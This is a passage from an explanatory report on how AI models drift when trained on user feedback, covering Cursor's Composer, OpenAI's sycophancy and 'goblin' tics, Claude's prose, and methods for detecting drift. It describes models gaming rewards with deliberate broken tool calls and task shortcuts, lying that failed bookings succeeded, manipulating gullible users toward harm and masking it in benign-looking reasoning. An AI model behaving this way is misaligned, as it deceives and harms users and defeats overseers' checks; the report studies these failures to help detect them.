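Pressure to please users can also return by routes other than the reward. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that chooses which models to release based on usage is running the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues simulated, even if it no longer trains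 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Cursor's Composer

Composer's training is the closest published match to the retailer's cycle, though it runs much faster. Cursor described the training in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, a site with data science courses.

Jackson and colleagues report modest improvements in A/B tests of Composer 1.5. Edits persisted in customers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. They give no margins of error, but differences of this size could easily be real, since each cycle uses billions of tokens of customer interactions.

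The same programme produced the two tricks described earlier. Composer made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and it asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate. They may have been, but the behaviour could also spread without any planning. Suppose an honest attempt at some task always fails and earns −1, while an attempt with a broken call is discarded and so in effect earns zero. With β at 1 and each update anchored to the previous checkpoint, broken calls that start as 1% of attempts would reach 60% after five updates. Five updates take about a day at Cursor's pace, though the real spread was presumably slower.

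The clarifying questions were harder to recognise as a fault, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never penalised asking too many questions, so training kept pushing Composer to ask more. The engineers caught this by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

Cursor's main measures of success might not have revealed this drift. Suppose 70 of 100 requests call for easy edits and 30 for risky ones. If customers keep 90% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones, 78% of all edits survive. If Composer instead asks a question in each of the 30 risky cases and never makes the edit, the survival rate rises to 90%, but customers end up with 63 useful edits instead of 78. Dissatisfied follow-ups might also fall, since a customer who answers a question is not complaining. There is no evidence that this effect produced the gains in Cursor's A/B tests,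 but the example shows why the engineers needed to count edits as well as measure the share that survived.

A later version found other shortcuts during training that did not involve customers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found these workarounds by using AI agents to monitor the training.

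### Do real users expose a bad reward?

As mentioned earlier, Jackson and colleagues expect real users to expose such tricks. Each attempt then becomes, in effect, a bug report.

The GPT-4o case is hard to reconcile with this. Users tried HH before the launch and liked it, and their approval was the main reason OpenAI released it over its own testers' objections. If OpenAI had relied only on the ratings, it would have had a reason to keep going.

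But users did expose the problem within days. OpenAI learned of it from its most vocal users, who complained publicly about the model as a whole, rather than from the average rating of individual answers. Someone may enjoy a single compliment and only later notice that the model compliments everything. Cursor's argument is therefore stronger for feedback that isn't part of the reward, such as written complaints that a person reads. Once a signal is part of the reward, training pushes the model to satisfy it, which makes the signal less useful as a warning.

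Users also have no reason to object to some mistakes. Flattery feels good at the time, and the retailer would probably first hear about improper refunds from its finance department rather than from customers.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them, and their ratings would barely affect the result even if they rated the model badly. Researchers have used simulated users to test whether training can teach a model to treat people like these differently from everyone else.

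Jackson and colleagues say that Composer now usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as Cursor's agents take on longer tasks, because the customer will be judging a finished piece of work. The retailer could similarly wait to score a conversation until it has audited the refund, though this would slow its updates.

Cursor's logs have since helped train a different model, Grok 4.5. Cursor announced it in July 2026, having trained it jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them from developers' sessions with coding agents. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor that August and later renamed the product Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). A model trained on another model's logged answers can pick up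 its habits even after the reward that created them is gone, which is roughly what happened with OpenAI's goblins.

### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, and the habit continued in later versions.

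With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a larger increase in mentions of goblins, and OpenAI looked again. This time it found that the mentions were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, which had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

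The prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit was growing from version to version. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't, and to check how each reward had scored them. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

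So the original push toward goblins came from personality training, not from customer ratings. The case is evidence about what happens when a company trains new models on the outputs of old ones, but it is not evidence that ratings cause drift.

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The formula for the ideal update would predict no change outside the Nerdy prompt, because it treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change made for one can affect the others. If the retailer rewarded a warm, apologetic tone in replies to complaints about late deliveries, for example, the assistant could also start apologising in disputes and end up giving refunds.

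Next, the tic entered other training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, and the model then produces it more often. Some of the model's answers are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics.

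After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed its goblin references immediately. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction. OpenAI also published a command for users who want the goblin references back.

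The evidence for this explanation is better than in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI compared rewards on matched answers, followed the habit through training with and without the prompt, and found it in the later data. The habit also persisted in GPT-5.5, which was never released with the Nerdy personality, as one would expect if the fine-tuning data carried it. But OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward or the contaminated examples, and it says only that the evidence suggests the habit spread from Nerdy training.

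Goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because they are rare in normal answers and anyone can search for the word. Even so, the search took some judgement, since most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. No keyword identifies a habit of conceding refunds, which can appear in thousands of differently worded replies, each polite and reasonable on its own. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has planted a goblin habit on purpose to test whether a feedback dataset's internal features can reveal such a preference.

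### Claude's prose in 2026

In the second half of 2026, many people complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse writers. On September 23, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, blamed the rewards used in reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. He said that models released after Claude Opus 4.6 had trained more on maths and code, and had practised writing technical explanations for other AI models, so they learned a dense style that suits a reader with an enormous working memory.

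Customers' ratings were again not the cause. If anything, human readers had too little influence on the reward. Kernion said that the more a company trains on maths and code, the more it has to reward clear, concise explanations to compensate. According to Kernion, Anthropic struck a better balance in Opus 5.5, though Kernion did not claim that the new model wrote better than Opus 4.6.

Studies of the text fit at least part of this explanation. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and relative clauses that leave out "that", as in "the refund the customer wanted". The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations and varied between models. According to *AI writing has become harder to read.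 This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026), the researchers also blame optimisation for maths, code and reasoning. Measuring finished text can show that the style is dense, but not which reward caused it.

The marketing agency Graphite compared successive versions more directly. It gave ten models the same prompt and had them write articles on 9,974 topics that human writers had also covered (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). Because the prompt was fixed, differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 count as behavioural drift in the sense used here, this time in a direction that Anthropic wanted. Graphite scored how far each model's overall use of words differed from the human writers', and the score fell 19%, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5.

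Users had been tracking Claude's habits informally for much longer. In *Claudialect*, Jadhav (2026) describes a July 2025 bug report in which Claude Code asked whether to delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and Claude Code answered "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav says such phrases usually follow the same course: someone files a bug report, a website starts counting uses of the phrase, it ends up on a mug, and the next model stops using it. Jadhav adds that only a new model can change phrases that come from training. This claim is too strong if OpenAI's stopgap prompt for GPT-5.5 worked even partly, although a prompt can only suppress a habit.

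Public complaints like these are mostly about habits that are easy to spot. The use of em dashes, probably the best-known sign of AI prose, fell by 99% in Opus 5.5, but the overall difference from human word use fell far less. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that the model used at least twice as often as people did.

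## What happens when researchers train models on user feedback under controlled conditions?

The GPT-4o case left it unclear how much users' ratings had contributed to the flattery. In an experiment, researchers can decide what users reward, train a model on that feedback and compare it with the original model.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and unusually detailed experiment of this kind. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained open model from Meta, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

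### Training on simulated users

Each round resembled one of the retailer's weeks. The current model answered a new batch of users, and a second language model, acting as the user, rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model only on those. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which is related to DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad, so a company wouldn't have to construct pairs. They continued until ratings stopped rising and kept the checkpoint with the highest ratings, as a company might.

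The conversations were of four kinds, including therapy chats and political chats. In the therapy chats, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it. The trained model learned to give that support. It told one pharmacist with a gambling habit that taking medicine from work to sell was a clever plan. In the political chats, it learned to agree with whatever the user seemed to believe, including the belief that violence is necessary.

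In advice chats, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as skip their medication. Another model decided whether each user went ahead. Those who did enjoyed it and tended to rate the chatbot better afterwards. The trained chatbot left out the drawbacks, which made many more users go ahead.

The booking chats most resemble customer support. The chatbot's booking tool always failed, the user couldn't see the error, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. The model learned to announce that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the user might not want the trip after all. The retailer's assistant could learn to say that a refund is on its way when the payment system has rejected it. Even a careful customer could rate that answer well, because they would give the rating before they could notice that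 the money hadn't arrived.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well outside the advice chats. KTO can only amplify differences among the answers that the model happens to produce, but that was enough for harmful behaviour to emerge. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in Google's open Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Some habits carried over to new situations. For example, a model trained only on advice chats consistently lied about bookings.

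### When only 2% of users reward harm

In those first runs, every user rewarded harmful answers, which is implausible for therapy because many people would prefer a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who would reward harmful answers, and a larger group who would not. Each chat began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

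Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating nearly everyone else properly. In one comparison, a user named Mateo asked for help with his anger at his kitchen staff and his wife. When the notes described Mateo as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When they described him as gullible, it said his staff and family were at fault and that his wife should be more submissive.

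The gameable users' small number didn't protect them, because ratings from the other 98% affect how the model treats gameable users only to the extent that it can't tell the two groups apart. Suppose a harmful answer gains one point with a gameable user and loses one point with anyone else. If the model can't tell who it is talking to, giving harmful answers raises its average score only when more than half of all users are gameable. But if some clue appears in the messages of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others, gameable users make up 65% of the people who show the clue, even when they are only 2% of all users. Giving harmful answers to the people who show the clue then raises the model's average score.

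The clue that identifies gameable users doesn't have to be about gullibility. In follow-up runs with half of the users gameable, the researchers replaced the notes about gullibility with hints about a favourite colour, and the model learned to target users who liked red. When they made the opening messages identical, so that only the user's later replies could reveal the group, the model became less accurate, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

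In a LessWrong post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable users probably matters more than their share. For example, a model can talk about Paris even though far less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If they are right, a product with more users is more exposed, because 2% of ten million users is 200,000 people.

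Targeting also keeps averages low. If the retailer's assistant learned to concede every dispute with 2% of customers and treated the rest as before, its overall concession rate would rise only from 2% to about 4%.

### What the safety tests missed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran three public benchmarks on the trained models and reported the results in the version of their paper published at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The first measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution depends on whether the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the third, the model completes the start of a sentence 25 times, and the score is how often at least one of the 25 endings is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

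| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The booking model had learned to lie to customers, but its benchmark scores were the same as before training. The model that targeted 2% of therapy users scored slightly better than the original. The benchmarks contain no notes about gullible users and no failed bookings, so they don't trigger the behaviors the models had learned.

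A reader of the post asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if they included the stored notes about a gameable user. The researchers replied that a company could afford to run such tests regularly with every user's notes, and that these would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour but not all of it. The tests can only work this way if the company's notes contain the clue that a user is gameable.

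Asking a model to write out its reasoning didn't help much either. The trained therapy model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training had never involved written reasoning. In one test, the prompt said that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine. The model recommended the drug anyway and wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". An engineer searching this reasoning for signs of bad intent would usually have found concern for the user's welfare.

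### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing general safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it greatly improved the benchmark scores, as the table shows. The resulting model looked considerably safer than the original Llama but still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy chats, so the added safety data made the problem harder to notice.

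The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm scale, and they also tried training the model against the rejected answers. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no method was clearly best, and the remaining harm had two causes.

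In therapy chats, the judge was good at spotting harm and by the end was rejecting almost every conversation, but the model still got worse. Among the answers that passed, mildly indulgent ones earned higher ratings than cautious ones. The researchers think the model extrapolated from that difference to extreme behaviour that had never received a thumbs-up. Filtering out the worst answers doesn't help if the more harmful of the remaining answers still get higher ratings.

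In booking chats, the judge missed the subtler tricks, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. When one user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles for several films, the model suggested trying a shorter film first and didn't mention that the system had failed. If the retailer filtered out wrongful refunds in the same way, the assistant might learn to discourage customers from pursuing refunds they were owed.

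### How realistic was the experiment?

The simulated users were language models following a prompt, and Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, since real booking tools don't always fail and risky choices don't usually turn out well. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. They add that only a small minority of real users would have to give feedback like this for the behaviour to emerge, and the 2% test supports that claim.

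But their gameable minority was unusually easy to learn from, because the notes stated outright that these users were gullible and every conversation received a rating. If users rated only 0.6% of turns, as they did in Cider Chat, and 2% of users were gameable, 100,000 turns would produce about 12 ratings from the gameable group. That would greatly slow the learning in a small product, but a product with ten million turns a day would still collect 1,200 such ratings daily.

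The optimisation was also stronger and simpler than in most products, since the model trained on the highest and lowest ratings of a single kind until those ratings stopped rising. Williams and colleagues answer that KTO is a stand-in for better methods, which should find manipulative behaviour more easily. This is a fair reply about the algorithm, but it doesn't address the other rewards companies use, which can limit bad behaviour. The runs with added safety data come closest to testing the effect of those rewards, and the results are not encouraging.

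The researchers didn't run the training loop on real people because of cost and ethics. But there is some evidence that people do reward manipulation they can't see. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a study by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Sabour and colleagues gave the advisers that objective, so the study shows that ratings can be wrong but not that training would teach a model to exploit them.

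### Feedback from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real reactions from users of Meta's AI chatbot, who put a heart on about one reply in 1,000. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to train versions of a much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters. They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

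| | No heart reward | Moderate (weight 0.1) | Aggressive (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users liked both new versions more, although the margin of error for the first gain is wide, from about 1% to 19%. The replies became more cheerful but less helpful, and safety scores fell. The reward model tended to give proper refusals low scores because users seldom reacted to them with a heart. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly.

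People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Training on hearts therefore rewarded goodbyes, even though the goodbyes hadn't caused the hearts, and the model learned to end conversations. Even this small advantage is enough to explain the increase, because imitating the replies that got hearts would double the share of goodbyes each round, from 0.72% to 1.4% and then to 2.8%. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye at every turn when the user's messages were unclear. The retailer's model could easily learn the same habit, because satisfied customers tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat.

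Meta could predict approval well. Across ten earlier models, the heart reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts those models received from live users. But the score doesn't show what a model does to get those hearts. Han and colleagues found the changes in tone with a sentiment classifier and by reading replies. They say these methods don't scale and can miss finer changes, and they call for more investment in interpretability. They also note that the problem is harder when users, rather than researchers, define what the reward measures.

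These effects are far milder than encouraging drug use, and are probably a better guide to what a large company would see on average. They don't rule out targeting, because the published measures are mostly averages over all users. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so it would make sense to look for targeting there.

Real feedback can also make a model worse simply because it is noisy. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers used KTO to train two small models towards replies that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. With feedback from one set of chat logs, Vicuna-7B fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests, and stayed at 6.09 on the easier MT-Bench. Mistral-7B improved on both, and improved greatly on WildBench with feedback from a second set of logs.

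Some of the noise came from GPT-4o-mini's labelling of users' messages as praise, criticism or neither, which matched human readers' only 55% of the time on fully labelled conversations. Some came from the users, who sometimes tried to encourage a model by praising it for going along with a jailbreak. Refusals were about as common among criticised replies as among the rest, so in these logs the pressure against refusing seems to have come more from praise for complying than from complaints about refusals.

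A few users can also shift a model that everyone shares by giving feedback strategically, a risk that *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements over strong baselines from training on real conversations, and predicts major further gains if a deployed model kept learning from its own conversations. *Position* (2026) argues that systems with a measurable reward, such as how often programmers accept a suggestion, should keep learning after release. However, the improvements in the first paper, like the results of the two studies above, came from a fixed set of conversations, so none of the three could observe the feedback loop that Williams and colleagues simulated, in which each version of the model shapes the feedback that trains the next.

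### Agents that learn from their own experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or working methods. They call harmful changes of this kind "misevolution". One of their experiments closely resembles the retailer's case. A simulated customer-service agent kept records of its conversations and their ratings, and consulted them when new customers arrived. The researchers followed the agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds.

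The agent's behaviour stayed steady for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. The logs show that between those rounds, it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure the size of the change precisely, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in which past records showed a bad shortcut earning good ratings. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut in more than 60% of the cases, against the interests of the user or the company. No model did so without the records. Telling the models to treat the records as references and not rules lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

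None of this changed the models' weights, so it isn't behavioural drift as defined here, and deleting the records would undo it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) also studies agents that learn from deployment feedback while their weights stay frozen. But if the retailer's assistant had such a memory, the refunds it granted would appear in the next week's training data with their high ratings, so one lucky refund could also affect the weights.

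An agent can also become less safe through experience unrelated to safety. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. With those notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%.

Researchers also found a slower drift in models' weights. Small models that trained by setting themselves coding tasks and solving them became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. There were no users, so user ratings can't have caused the decline. Safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the coding training.

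## How much drift can be detected from inputs and outputs alone?

A decline that gradual is easy to miss unless somebody compares the versions carefully. A company can compare them without looking inside the model, by studying what customers send, how the model answers and how often particular outcomes occur. Most methods for doing this come from older fields such as credit scoring and factory quality control. They work well for changes that someone has thought to measure, but they often need far more data than people expect.

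### Comparing the inputs

Banks have long had a version of this problem. A bank that scores loan applicants may wait a year to learn who defaults, so it checks in the meantime whether new applicants still resemble the people whose records it used to build its model. It sorts both groups into categories and usually computes the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

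By the usual rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes and criticises this rule.

The retailer could sort its conversations in the same way. If disputes grow from 5% of conversations to 15%, the PSI is 0.12, which counts as a small change even though it triples the number of improper refunds. The index is even less sensitive to changes in rare outcomes. Applied to the results of disputes, it would be about 0.006 for a rise in wrongful concessions from 2% to 3.3%. Even the rise to 13% after 20 updates would give only 0.22, which also counts as small.

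Du Pisanie and colleagues add that the rule of thumb ignores sample size, and that the index becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the two periods. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, are too sensitive to sample size. A two-sample test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large if both samples came from the same source, and with enough data it flags differences too small to matter. In one of their examples, the share of men among a bank's clients moves from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 clients, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the population is classed as unstable.

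Another measure they discuss, the largest relative change in any category, may suit the retailer better. It would show the move from 2% to 3.3% as a rise of more than 60%, though a very small category can also rise that much by chance.

All these measures depend on choosing the right categories. The retailer could instead train a classifier to tell old conversations from new ones. The retailer would mix equal numbers of each, train on part of the mixture and test on the rest. Guessing would get about 500 of 1,000 test conversations right, so a score above about 526 would suggest a real difference.

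A classifier can find differences that nobody anticipated, but many will be harmless, such as fewer mentions of Christmas in January. Comparing inputs also reveals drift only in the training data, and the assistant's behaviour can drift even when the inputs do not.

### Replaying fixed prompts

The retailer measures behavioural drift by replaying its 1,000 archived disputes on every checkpoint, keeping the system prompt and other settings fixed and allowing for chance variation in the answers.

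Some of that variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but in practice its answers still vary. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) ran identical prompts 20 or 30 times on two small models and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At a temperature of zero, the result was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves, or about seven different answers in 30 runs. It was 0.09 for a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new answer.

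This is only variation in one model's wording, though Nicholson calls it drift. Two differently worded refusals are the same decision, so the retailer should score whether each reply grants the refund, not whether the text has changed.

The number of replies it needs depends mainly on the size of the change it wants to detect. Select Statistics, a consultancy with an online calculator, gives this formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂:

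responses per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. The table applies the formula to the drift described earlier, in which each update multiplies the odds of a wrongful concession by about 1.105.

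| Updates | Concession rate | Responses per version, compared with the original | Responses per version, compared with the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 76,000 | 76,000 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 2,500 | 52,000 |
| 10 | 5.3% | 510 | 33,000 |

(The calculations use unrounded rates, such as 2.206% after one update.)

One pass through the archive is nearly useless for checking a single update. It would flag a rise in the concession rate from 2.0% to 2.2% about 6% of the time, and its false alarm rate is 5%. If the retailer compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, there would be a roughly even chance that ten updates in a row raised no alarm. By then the concession rate would be 5.3%, and comparing one pass on the latest checkpoint with one on the original would detect the change about 97% of the time.

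The retailer should therefore keep a fixed early version for comparison. It should also compare each checkpoint with the previous one to find which update introduced a sudden fault. Planned improvements will accumulate in the comparison with the fixed baseline, along with unplanned changes, but resetting the baseline after each release would have the same weakness as using a reference model that moves with every update.

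The retailer could get 76,000 responses without collecting more disputes by replaying each archived dispute 76 times. It might need fewer responses, because the formula overstates the random variation when some disputes are much more likely than others to end in a concession. But the retailer would learn only about the kinds of dispute in the archive.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023

The best-known test of this kind shows how the choice of prompts can mislead. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their first results, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

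Every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, reports that tests with 500 composite numbers showed the March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version nearly always guessed that it was composite. The critics concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but they found no evidence that it had lost ability. They also objected to the coding test, which checked only whether the whole answer would run as a program. The June version added text around its code, so its answers failed even when the code was correct.

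In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. The critics used only products of two primes and left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version often wrote out its steps and could identify even numbers, while the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step and called almost everything composite.

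The retailer could easily repeat the mistake in the first version of the study. If its archive contains only requests from customers who aren't owed a refund, an assistant that refuses everybody gets a perfect score, so the archive needs valid claims too.

Chen and colleagues also measured response length and how often the two versions gave different final answers to the same question, neither of which requires knowing the correct answer. On the prime-number questions, the average response length fell from 638 characters to about 4. When they asked GPT-4 to count "happy numbers", which are defined using the squares of their digits, 67.6% of its answers changed between versions. Measures like these can reveal a large change on a task that nobody has graded, but they don't show whether the change is an improvement.

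### Tracking rates in live traffic

An archive goes out of date as customers find new ways to press for refunds, so a company also needs to watch its live conversations. Cursor's engineers did this and noticed that Composer was making fewer edits. The retailer could track how often the assistant grants refunds or transfers customers to a human agent, and how often customers contact it again.

Live traffic provides less evidence about disputes than its volume suggests. If 5% of conversations are disputes, collecting 2,500 disputes takes 50,000 conversations, and collecting 76,000 takes about 1.5 million. The mix of disputes also changes from week to week. The retailer can partly correct for this by computing the concession rate separately for each type of dispute, such as late returns or damaged goods, and then averaging the rates with fixed weights. This corrects only for differences the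 retailer has recorded.

Measuring drift also requires deciding which refunds were wrong. Companies often use another language model as the judge, and its errors make drift harder to detect. Suppose the judge misses 10% of wrongful concessions and wrongly flags 1% of correct refusals. If the true rate rises from 2.0% to 3.3%, the measured rate rises from 2.8% to 3.9%, and detecting the change takes about 4,100 disputes per version instead of 2,500. If the judge's supplier updates it, the measured rate can change even when the assistant hasn't.

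### Testing after every update

Testing frequent updates also produces false alarms. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can, makes about 146 releases a month. If it tests each one at the 5% level, it should expect about seven false alarms a month even if the model isn't drifting. Engineers who have to investigate that many will probably start to ignore the alarms.

The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence in each test. The company could divide the significance level by 146, which would keep the chance of any false alarm in a month to about 5%. Detecting one of the retailer's updates would then take about 190,000 responses per version instead of 76,000.

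A sequential alarm instead accumulates evidence over time. The classic version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a page in the manual of a statistics program, gives the rule for detecting a rise:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the number of standard errors by which this week's rate exceeds the baseline. The sum S starts at zero and can't go below it. Each week, the program adds zₜ and subtracts an allowance, k, so that small random rises don't build up. A common choice for k is half the size of the change that matters. The program raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. DIDSR, a division of the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a version for monitoring AI that keeps a second sum to detect falls.

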